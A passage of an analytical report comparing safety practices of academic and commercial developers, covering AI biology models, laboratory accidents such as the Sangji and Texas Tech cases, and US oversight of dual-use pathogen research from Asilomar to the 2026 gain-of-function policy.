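Some of the most prominent academic projects did take precautions. The developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. Epoch AI names Evo 2 among the few biology-specific models whose developers assessed the risks and tested for dangerous abilities before release. Leaving out the viral genomes made the model less useful to people who study human viruses or design vaccines. The AI company Scale and several research partners later found that excluding data is only an imperfect safeguard for open-weight models.

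The Stanford and Arc Institute researchers who designed bacteriophage genomes in 2025 relied partly on the same kind of exclusion. They also based their designs on ΦX174, a bacteriophage that laboratories have handled safely for decades.

No frontier AI law required these precautions, and the groups had no commercial product to protect, so the two cases support the premise that academics can be careful without outside pressure. However, the researchers chose them when designing the projects, so the precautions probably delayed publication very little. The cases do not show whether the same researchers would have taken a precaution that delayed them by several months while a rival was close behind.

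Other academics want firmer rules for their own field. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* for guardrails on the most dangerous abilities. The group includes a chemical engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and specialists in health security and law.

### Alpaca, released and withdrawn in 2023

Alpaca, a low-cost imitation of ChatGPT built at Stanford, is the best-known case of an academic group withdrawing a language model. In March 2023 the group fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. It put a public demonstration online and published the examples and the training code.

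To limit misuse, the researchers filtered the Alpaca demonstration with OpenAI's moderation tool, watermarked the model's answers so that people could trace them, and banned commercial use. They also warned that Alpaca could produce falsehoods and offensive text. About a week later they took the demonstration down, partly because the filters had proved inadequate.

By the time the Stanford group took down its demonstration of Alpaca, other people had already used the published recipe to make similar models, so the removal stopped very little. The group left the recipe public and later added a file that let anyone with LLaMA's weights reconstruct Alpaca's. It had presented the release as a way to help academics study the faults of such models, and they would need exactly these materials to do so.

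Alpaca was far too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe, so the case is weak evidence of how a group would treat a dangerous model. It does suggest that universities may find it easier than companies to close a service, since they have no customers to lose, though companies have also done so. In November 2022, Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism.

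### How companies compare

AI companies compete for customers and investors, and their researchers also compete for scientific credit. One academic whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed thought company laboratories had invested so much in research that they could not bear to lose their claim to novelty when a conference rejected a paper. If pressure alone determined how many precautions developers take, companies would take fewer than universities.

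Epoch AI describes risk assessments and tests for dangerous biological abilities as standard practice for frontier language models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that developers of these models have committed to researching, applying and sharing safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards for the company's models and announces a summit on biodefence.

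Judging companies by their documents is generous, because a firm can publish a framework and then apply it poorly. The documents also varied widely in detail in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic explained the main features of their filters for biological requests, while Google DeepMind disclosed very little about its own.

The tests that companies publish may not be very informative either. Epoch AI's June 2025 analysis *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that these tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, mainly because the tests were limited in what they could show. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in adding stricter precautions. Even an imperfect test gives outsiders something to criticise, and most academic releases in biology come with no such test.

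Universities publish more research on safety than companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 795 safety and reliability papers from six universities and 383 from five companies between January 2020 and March 2025, and found that only the academics still gave much attention to ethics and bias. But a university can publish many papers on safety without checking the models that its other departments release.

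### Possible reasons for the difference

Companies and universities differ in their use of safeguards partly because they make different kinds of products. Nearly all the frontier language models with safeguards filter requests or answers, but a group that releases its code and weights cannot enforce such filters. Of the 17 other models with safeguards, only one filtered requests or answers, and six were trained on data from which the developers had removed dangerous sequences. A fair comparison would be between biology models from universities and those from companies, but Epoch AI does not publish separate figures for them. It also has little information on the models that drug and biotechnology companies keep private.

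Companies may be more careful than universities because the law now gives them safety duties that most universities don't have. But the law can't explain how the difference began, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, about two years before California passed SB 53. Official pressure may still have mattered, since leading companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish such frameworks. Biology models could help test the legal explanation, because state laws on frontier AI mostly do not cover models built for one narrow purpose. If the law makes companies careful, their biology models should lack safeguards about as often as academic ones do.

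Differences in money and staff could also explain much of the gap. A large company can employ biosecurity specialists and pay outside testers, while a university group of twelve may know nobody who could design a misuse test. Evo 2 fits this explanation because it was an unusually large project backed by many institutions. A direct test would be to offer academic groups a quick, free assessment and count how many accept, since a lack of resources would not explain a refusal. The calculator that RAND plans to offer developers could serve this purpose if RAND recorded who used it.

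The third possibility is that companies take more precautions because their models are more dangerous. Frontier language models are useful in many fields and have a vast number of users, whereas a typical academic tool does one job for a few specialists. If this is the main reason, more dangerous academic models should also have more safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov's finding that the most capable biology models have more safeguards supports this explanation, but two of their examples, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, came from well-funded companies, and the effects of capability and money are hard to separate in such a small group. Matching RAND's danger ratings to Epoch AI's records of safeguards would allow a comparison of equally dangerous models from rich and poor developers, but nobody seems to have published one.

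ESM3, which a company developed, can be compared informally with Evo 2, which a non-profit institute and universities developed. Both are large biology models with open weights, and both developers removed dangerous viral data before training, although the frontier laws did not require them to. Two models are too few to prove much, but the kind of model and the size of the project seem to have mattered more here than whether the developer had something to sell.

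Publication pressure could add to any of these causes. To isolate its effect, researchers could compare equally dangerous academic models on topics with many competing groups and on topics with few, or those released just before a conference deadline with those released at other times. If the models developed under more pressure had fewer risk assessments, that would be the first direct evidence that competition for credit affects safety precautions. But Epoch AI's database contains only about a dozen risk assessments for models other than frontier language models, so for now such a study could detect only a very large effect.

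## Safety in university laboratories compared with industry

If researchers without a product to sell had little reason to cut corners, university laboratories should be at least as safe as industrial ones. Chemistry and biology offer a fairly direct test of this, because universities and companies do similar work with similar chemicals and organisms. Nobody has accident figures good enough to settle the question, but university researchers report taking fewer precautions than industrial researchers do.

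### The claim that academic labs are eleven times as dangerous

In 2013, research executives from Dow, Corning and DuPont wrote to the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* that researchers were 11 times as likely to be injured at a university as in a company laboratory. They credited the figure to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. Lab Manager's *Safer Science* and others repeated it.

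Jyllian Kemsley, a journalist, checked the figure soon afterwards, and Chemjobber (2013), a chemistry blog, reproduced the result. The executives had compared the injury rate for whole academic institutions, including groundskeepers and dining-hall staff, with the rate for all of Dow. A Dow safety manager told Kemsley that the company's research laboratories had about the same rate per employee as the rest of the company. The comparison therefore roughly reflected the injury rate in Dow's laboratories but did not isolate the rate in academic ones.

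The magazine added a correction three years later, quoted in full in *There are no available national statistics about injury and illness rates* (Chemjobber, 2016). It points out that the university rates may also leave out injuries to students, who do much of the laboratory work. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than eleven.

Other estimates are no better supported. *Source of the OSHA statement* (Owens, 2016) repeats a figure of 10 to 100 times, but the person who originated it admitted that it did not come from a single dataset. In Scientific American's *Danger in School Labs*, the president of the Laboratory Safety Institute says surveys find that incidents are much more common in academic laboratories. But *Translating Industrial Lab Safety Practices to Academia*, from the chemical engineers' professional body AIChE, states that academic laboratories have fewer serious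 incidents and deaths than the chemical industry. Both claims could be right, because the chemical industry includes factories.

*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020), the most thorough search for data, found that no university, regulator or professional body had compiled the yearly number of accidents in academic laboratories. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, had recorded 120 in academic research laboratories since 2001, with 96 serious injuries and three deaths. But universities had to report only severe accidents, and calculating a rate would also require the number of people working in the laboratories. The only proper study across several institutions covered 574 accidents in Colorado between 1966 and 1984, 81% of them in teaching laboratories. No dataset supports the factor of eleven, or any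 other factor, for comparing academic laboratories with industry.

### What researchers report about their own precautions

Surveys allow a comparison of precautions. *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety* (2015) describes how Imke Schröder and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) analysed 1,244 American responses to an international survey. The table combines the sample sizes with Ménard and Trant's figures for the share of researchers who said they consistently wore protective equipment.

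| | University | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 991 | 133 | 120 |
| Consistently wore a lab coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wore eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |

If these were random samples, the gap of 21 percentage points between universities and industry in wearing lab coats would have a margin of error of about seven points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. A more serious worry is that people chose whether to respond and described their own behaviour. Ménard and Trant point out that respondents tend to give the answers they think they should, and that nobody had checked such answers by watching people work. Company employees may be especially reluctant to admit breaking a rule. Differences in the type of work may also explain some of the gap, since university researchers were more likely to wear protective equipment when they thought their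 work was risky.

Most government laboratories, like universities, have no product to sell, so comparing the two helps to separate the profit motive from other causes. Government researchers reported using eye protection more often than university researchers did, by 15 points. The difference in lab coat use was small enough to be chance. Something other than the profit motive therefore seems to affect how careful people are, and closer management may be one cause.

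Galitzer (2015) reports in *Lab safety* that 45% of the academics surveyed had been hurt in the laboratory at some point and 30% had seen a major injury, yet about 90% felt safe at work. Galitzer gives no figures for industry, so the survey can't show whether university or industry laboratories had more accidents.

*From Survey to Action* (2026), a newer survey of 245 laboratory workers at a large American university, found the same confidence. Of those surveyed, 96% described their laboratory as safe, although 52% also described its work as moderate or high risk. Only 68% said that their laboratory recorded near misses, meaning events that could have hurt someone but did not. The survey had no industrial comparison group. It suggests that researchers don't generally resent inspection, since 89% of those familiar with the university's safety audits found them helpful. Most of those who did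 not find them helpful were professors.

### The death of Sheri Sangji

Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji was a 23-year-old research assistant in Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory at UCLA. On 29 December 2008 she was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, when it spilled and set fire to her clothes. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

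Ménard and Trant describe failures at every level of the university. Sangji had not clamped the bottle and was using a plastic syringe instead of a glass one, against the manufacturer's instructions. Harran knew that she had little experience of working alone but had not trained her to handle such chemicals. A more senior researcher, who may have given her some general guidance, did not believe he had ever read the instructions. UCLA had no official policy requiring protective equipment, and in the previous 14 months it had failed to tell the state regulator about two similar accidents in other groups.

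The university had also been warned by its own staff, who inspected this laboratory two months before the accident and sent Harran a list of 31 problems, according to *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013). About half concerned matters such as missing signs and badly labelled waste, but the list also recorded that people were not wearing lab coats and that the laboratory held too much flammable material. *Rank Has Its Privileges* (Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey, 2022) adds that nobody went back to check whether Harran had fixed the problems. UCLA's safety officers already knew that many researchers went without protective equipment, but they had no power to penalise anyone.

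California's workplace regulator fined UCLA nearly $32,000. In December 2011 prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with felony breaches of safety law, apparently the first criminal case over an accident in an American academic laboratory. They dropped the charges against the board in 2012 after the university accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory. In 2014 Harran reached a settlement without pleading guilty, agreeing to pay $10,000 to a burn centre, do 800 hours of community service and teach summer chemistry courses. A judge later dismissed the charges against him. Basbug and colleagues call his conduct criminal negligence, but no court convicted him of it.

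These accounts describe a group whose safety depended on habits that people passed on informally, and a university that could see the danger but did not make anyone act on it. None of them mentions a race to publish. The case had little effect on Harran's scientific standing at first. In 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science announced his nomination as a fellow, and dropped it only after Sangji's family objected.

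### The explosion at Texas Tech

A year after Sangji's death, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye when a compound he was handling detonated. His project involved making explosive materials. The professors in charge had limited each batch to 100 milligrams, but the students had made about 10 grams, a hundred times as much.

The professors had a sensible limit in mind, but they told only some students about it and did not write it down. According to *Academic Lab Safety Under Examination* (2011), none of the students whom investigators interviewed knew of the limit, and the university treated its safety office as a "consultant".

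The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* attributes the explosion to systemic failings in the institution. The board's announcement, *CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident* (2011), describes failures of accountability and oversight by the professors who ran the project, the chemistry department and the university's administration. Each could have assumed that another was checking.

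### Why universities find professors hard to oversee

Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey spent six years observing how one American research university, which they call Eastern University, tried to fix this problem. Federal environmental inspectors had spent five days there in 1999 and recorded more than 3,000 violations, all but one of them minor. They objected mainly that they could not tell who was responsible for what. The university avoided a trial by agreeing to build a new safety system with clear lines of responsibility.

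The system made each professor responsible for their own laboratory. In Huising and Silbey's account, the committee designing it then spent years working on what should happen when a professor ignored a warning. A facilities coordinator, half joking, described what would probably happen. The laboratory's safety representative, usually a student or technician, raises a problem with the professor, who says "don't bother me". The department's safety coordinator and then the head of department try, and get the same answer. The matter then goes to the department's safety committee, whose members are mostly other professors who don't want to be bothered either.

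A company can put a manager in charge of a laboratory and dismiss that manager for ignoring safety rules. A university depends on its professors for grants and reputation, often cannot easily dismiss them, and regards their independence as part of academic freedom. Safety staff have lower status than professors and usually know less about the experiments. At Eastern, the head of radiation safety could remember only three cases that had reached the university's highest level in more than 25 years.

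Eastern's laboratories nevertheless became safer, according to Huising and Silbey in *Governing the gap*, because safety staff worked around the professors who would not cooperate. The staff built relationships across the university, found out how each laboratory worked and negotiated arrangements that kept it close to the rules. They also corrected many small problems on the spot. This seems to work well for unlabelled waste, but it leaves the professor free to ignore the system, and it needs staff who visit often and understand the hazard.

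Basbug and colleagues used inspection records from 236 laboratories at a major American university to test the role of status in laboratory safety. The records listed 5,057 violations between 2006 and 2010, an average of 6.6 per laboratory a year, ranging from untidiness to faulty fume hoods. Laboratories run by tenured professors, who hold permanent posts, had about three more violations a year than those run by untenured professors, after adjusting for laboratory size, department and how much the professor published.

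The tenure gap disappeared once Basbug and colleagues also took research funding into account, so money may matter more than job security. Doubling a professor's funding was associated with about half a violation more each year. When they compared each laboratory with itself as its funding changed, the estimate was similar but only marginally significant. Well-funded laboratories may also have more equipment for inspectors to fault. However, the inspectors' accounts support the explanation based on status. They described professors who denied that a rule mattered, disputed the finding, or delegated the repair to a student and took no further interest.

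These results complicate the argument that competition for credit makes academics careless. The National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) lists pressure to be productive and the influence of competitors among the factors that affect safety in academic laboratories. But professors without tenure, who can lose their jobs if they publish too little, are under the most pressure, and their laboratories had fewer violations. Basbug and colleagues reply that tenured professors at this university also faced strong pressure to publish. Even so, autonomy explains the records better than haste does.

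The university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, although it had done so for financial misconduct and scientific fraud. But after repeated failed inspections, a professor received a third letter warning that the university would halt the work and notify any federal funders. This credible threat always got results, even from professors who had ignored advice for months.

### Other explanations for the gap

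Many people in a university laboratory are students who are still learning, and they leave once they know the work well. Their inexperience could cause more accidents even if professors were as careful as industrial managers. Inexperience probably contributed to Sangji's death, but the senior researcher in her group had not followed the instructions either. Training can partly make up for inexperience, but universities often don't ensure that people receive it. Ménard and Trant report that only 35% of the academics in the UCLA survey had received any safety training from their professor beyond what the safety office provided.

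University researchers also change tasks more often than industrial researchers, who may repeat a procedure until they know its dangers. This is a good reason to expect more accidents per experiment at universities, through no fault of the researchers. It does less to explain differences in the use of protective equipment, because someone trying an unfamiliar reaction has more reason to wear goggles than someone repeating a familiar one.

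Under-reporting could distort the comparison in either direction. In the studies that Ménard and Trant reviewed, between 25% and 38% of laboratory workers had been in an accident that they did not report to their supervisor. There seem to be no comparable figures for industrial research. Companies that reward managers for low injury rates give them a reason to leave minor injuries unrecorded, so industry's recorded injury rates may be too low. Universities would face the same problem if they used accident counts in decisions about grants and tenure. Scientific American's *Safety in academic chemistry labs with some thoughts on incentives* suggests judging professors on their safety plans and on how they involve their groups in carrying them out.

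These explanations imply that university researchers may be no more reckless than industrial ones, but they do not support the premise that the lack of a product makes university researchers safer, and there is no sign that it does. The profit motive may even improve safety. An injured employee costs a company money and an explosion can stop production, so a firm, unlike a professor, has commercial reasons to enforce precautions.

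### What carries over to AI research

Academic AI labs are organised in much the same way. A professor chooses the projects, students and short-term researchers do most of the work, and the head of department rarely knows what a group is about to release. In the hypothetical virology group, the doctoral student who adapted the model might be the only person who knows which tests it has had, and that student will soon graduate. The professor might believe that nobody would publish the weights without a misuse test, as the Texas Tech professors believed they had set a limit.

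The hazards differ in ways that mostly make AI harder to oversee. Chemists who don't wear eye protection risk their own eyes, yet more than a third of the academics surveyed did not wear it consistently. The risk from skipping a misuse test falls on the lives of strangers instead. This difference is smaller for professors, who decide how a laboratory runs but often spend little time at the bench. In the 2026 survey, they made up 72% of the people who worked there for less than ten hours a week. But professors know the students who might be hurt and would probably have to answer for an accident.

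Chemists also get regular reminders of danger from spills and small fires, while an AI group can release many models without learning whether anyone has misused them. An inspector can see from the doorway that a chemist isn't wearing a lab coat, but has to ask for the results to find out whether an AI group tested a model for misuse.

Universities may have one advantage with AI, because groups training larger models often depend on a shared computing cluster. The cluster's managers already decide who can use it and could refuse time to a project without a safety assessment. They would have less influence over a group that adapts a model on four chips of its own.

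The timing of inspections matters more for AI than for most laboratory hazards, because inspectors cannot recall a model's weights once a group has published them. By contrast, the inspectors whom Basbug and colleagues studied could find the same faulty fume hood on several visits and send three letters before the professor repaired it.

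## What disputes over dual-use biology show

Most laboratory accidents hurt only the people in the room, but an escaped virus could kill people anywhere. Biologists have argued for half a century about dual-use research, which is done for good ends but has results that could also help someone cause serious harm. Most of the scientists involved worked at universities or public institutes and had no product to sell. Several times they agreed to hold back, usually together and with little harm to their careers. Outside reviewers have been strict with the few projects that reached them, but they may have missed many others.

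### The bird flu experiments of 2011

By 2011, the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, though it did not spread from person to person. That year, two groups with US government funding reported that they had altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam modified the bird virus itself, while Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a hybrid of H5N1 and a human flu strain.

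Fouchier announced the result at a conference in Malta in September, before any journal had published it. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

The two groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The editors consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research at that stage because of dual-use risk.

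In December the board voted unanimously that neither paper should appear in full. It wanted the authors to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, though approved researchers would still have received them, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board could not enforce its advice, but Erasmus Medical Center said its researchers would follow it despite their reservations.

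Three months later the board changed its mind. After reviewing new versions of the papers, it backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Fouchier had by then made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die, so the virus sounded less alarming than it had in Malta. Officials had also found no practical way to share the missing details with some scientists but no one else. Both papers appeared in full in mid-2012.

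The Dutch government had more power over the Fouchier paper than the American board did. It required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised version to *Science*, and granted one in April 2012.

### Whether the two groups were racing

The participants do not describe their work as a race. In *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier says he was not convinced by respected virologists who thought H5N1 "could never become airborne between mammals". He compared the work to improving earthquake forecasts. He wanted to publish the mutations so that health officials who found them in wild viruses would know to stamp out the outbreak quickly. He thought terrorists had much easier options than this virus.

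Proving eminent colleagues wrong is a good way to win scientific credit, though, and two laboratories were pursuing the same result at the same time. Scientists seldom say they made a choice to win credit, so their silence about it is little evidence that it didn't motivate them. But neither group seems to have skipped a laboratory precaution to finish first.

The timing of the review is more revealing than the motives, because both groups had made their viruses and written their papers before the board considered whether the work was too dangerous to publish. The US government was partly to blame. The board had proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research in June 2007, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the board was still waiting for an official response when the dispute began. In March 2012 the government issued a policy covering 15 pathogens and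 toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. Epstein points out that this policy would have caught the bird flu work at the proposal stage.

In January 2012, with the papers still in dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues paused all work that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. When they ended it, they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting. The following month, the US health department issued a framework for funding such work.

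The rival groups could risk stopping because they promised publicly to stop together, which removes much of the fear that the other group will carry on. Both leading groups also had finished papers waiting to appear, so they lost little credit by pausing. Their moratorium is good evidence that competitors can coordinate, but it gives little reason to think that one group would stop alone with a rival close behind.

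### American review from 2014 to 2024

Agreement on lasting rules took much longer. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, still saw no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research. That year federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. The laboratories had no product to sell, and Epstein remarks that their safety procedures should have been among the best in the country.

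In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier for them to catch through the air. An agency head could make an exception if the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The health department's pause lasted until December 2017, when a review process replaced it.

That process applied to proposals likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning a pathogen that, because it was deliberately enhanced, would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. Officials outside the funding agency judged each proposal by eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic.

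Epstein considers a credible source the most important requirement. If a pathogen is unlikely to arise except through research, studying it offers little protection, and the laboratory becomes the most likely source of an outbreak.

Only four projects went through this review in about seven years. *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, lists the outcomes. The department approved two bird flu projects referred in 2018, one from Kawaoka's laboratory and one from Fouchier's, but required changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. NIH, the main US funder of medical research, referred the other two in 2019 and 2024, and the department refused to fund their enhancement work.

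The reviewers changed or blocked all four projects they saw, although each had already passed scientific peer review. This suggests that outside review can remove a substantial share of the risk (*r* in the comparison of *p* × *r* × *H* with *C*) when reviewers look for the right danger and control the funding.

The main weakness was that so few projects reached the reviewers. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, but their answers still imply that dozens of institutions did such research, while reviewers saw less than one project a year. Either the respondents misunderstood a confusing definition or most of the relevant research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

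One likely cause is that the agency paying for the research also decided which proposals to refer. NIH decided that coronavirus research it supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology was outside both the funding pause and the later review. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to decide this because the rule left so much to judgement. NIH did require the researchers to stop and report if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, the non-profit that held the grant, had failed to report such growth promptly, but EcoHealth disputed this.

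Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that American oversight of pathogen research was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. This is compatible with Epstein's figures, since a rigorous review can still miss most of the work it was meant to cover. In 2023 Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended that the health department standardise the terms it used to pick out proposals. *High Risk Research* (GAO, 2026) reports that the department had still not done so by December 2025.

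In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy for all agencies. It extended review to pathogens that would cause only moderate disease, and it ended the automatic exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work. It also dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein calls the policy's biggest surprise.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function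 research gives an organism new or stronger traits, and the order targets research that makes a disease agent more harmful or easier to spread.

Reason (2025) noted in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy. The policy eventually appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In it, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes:

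- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Research that merely might lead to one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a new independent body, which must check that the project does not fall under the ban. To reduce missed referrals, researchers must state in writing whether their proposal could qualify, and their institution must certify the answer. The new body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. After a false answer, a researcher or university can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

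Little of this system was working by late 2026. The government had promised to set up the review body by mid-October and to issue guidance for institutions by mid-November. In early December, ASPR said only that details of the body would follow. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed in late November that universities were still waiting for NIH's guidance and that research NIH had already flagged remained on hold. A Chinese-language article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports 40 paused projects. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

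Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter control, said that officials could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The government went from reviewing four projects in seven years to halting 40 at once, so it has yet to show that it can identify the minority of projects that are dangerous.

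### Experiments outside the rules

American oversight has depended mainly on federal grants, so it has had little power over work funded in other ways. In 2018 virologists at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may be extinct in nature. They ordered the DNA by post from a commercial supplier, and the project cost about $100,000. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century.

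Tonix, an American drug company, funded the horsepox work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The case therefore illustrates how a university can do sensitive work for a company, though it is a poor test of scientists without a commercial motive. David Evans, who led the team, also wanted to settle the argument over whether anyone could build such a virus from scratch. He had told the Canadian authorities about the plan, but a World Health Organization committee later suggested that they might not have fully appreciated its significance.

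The dual-use committee of the journal *PLOS ONE* reviewed and approved the paper. As with H5N1, this review came after the researchers had made the virus.

In 2022, Boston University and NIH disagreed over whether the university needed federal permission for an experiment. Its researchers had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it did not need federal clearance because its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and it had paid for the experiments itself. But the researchers had acknowledged NIH grants in their paper, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, as Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) reports.

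The two sides disagreed about whether the virus had become more dangerous. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while the original strain killed all of them and Omicron killed none. The university considered the hybrid weaker because it compared it with the original strain, while critics considered it stronger because they compared it with Omicron. The mice were unusually vulnerable to infection, so these death rates are weak evidence of the danger to people. If a rule depends on whether an experiment "enhances" a pathogen, it has to specify which strain to compare the result with.

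The July 2026 policy partly closes this gap. Institutions with federal life science grants must now look for banned or doubtful kinds of research supported by other funders and report it every year. Institutions without such grants receive only "strong" encouragement to do the same. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on non-federal research within 180 days, but the policy leaves the question to a working group. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a Senate bill that would create a separate review board, would not settle the question either, because the board's task, as GAO describes it, is to approve federal funding.

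### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists have shown the most restraint when a line of research was new. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might spread resistance to antibiotics or cause cancer. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the likely risk, but to keep avoiding the most dangerous experiments.

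NIH turned these principles into guidelines for its grant-holders in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) credits those guidelines with establishing the framework for much of today's biosafety, and proposes replacing them with rules that cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

Restraint was fairly easy in 1974 because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and the pause lasted months and applied to everyone. It still required some sacrifice from signatories such as Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic method and had more to gain from it than almost anyone. Stanford applied for a patent on their method that November, during the pause.

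In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the guidelines while racing a Harvard team to copy the rat insulin gene in bacteria. It used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified as safe. The group said it had believed the material was approved. It destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with certified material. Nobody was hurt, and NIH certified the original material within months. This is one of the few known cases in which academics broke a safety rule during a race, though it does not prove that the race caused the breach. Companies were also taking an interest in insulin by then, so the groups were competing for more than scientific credit.

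The closest modern equivalent of Asilomar is the warning against mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and cause lethal infections that nothing could contain. They called on researchers not to build one and on funders not to support attempts to do so.

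Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared a federal grant for this work, gave up the project. The warning therefore meant a sacrifice for a few of them, but they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody was close to a publishable result. They also did not seek to restrict related research, including work on mirror-image molecules as medicines, which far more careers depend on.

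Scientists continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. That year, Epstein pointed out that the 2024 policy would not cover mirror organisms, because it applied only to changes to an existing pathogen. The July 2026 policy does cover them and bans federal funding for creating them. It came about 19 months after the December 2024 warning, which was unusually quick. However, no government has banned the research by law, and scientists disagree about whether to do so at this stage, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

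In the Asilomar and mirror life cases, scientists acted before they had dangerous results to publish, and in all three voluntary pauses the leading competitors stopped together. The hypothetical virology group would have to give up a nearly finished paper while its rivals carried on, which no group in these cases had to do.

### The case for the experiments

Virologists who defend this research argue that the same mutations already arise in nature, where nothing contains them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that the mutations in Fouchier's virus all existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain. If a few mutations could make bird flu contagious among people, it is useful to know which ones to look for.

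The practical benefits are harder to establish. GAO reviewed publications and interviewed eight experts, and found that such research had improved knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease. The experts broadly agreed that the research carried risks, but GAO found no broad agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments, the benefits that would justify those risks. This does not show that the research was useless, because basic research often takes decades to produce practical results.

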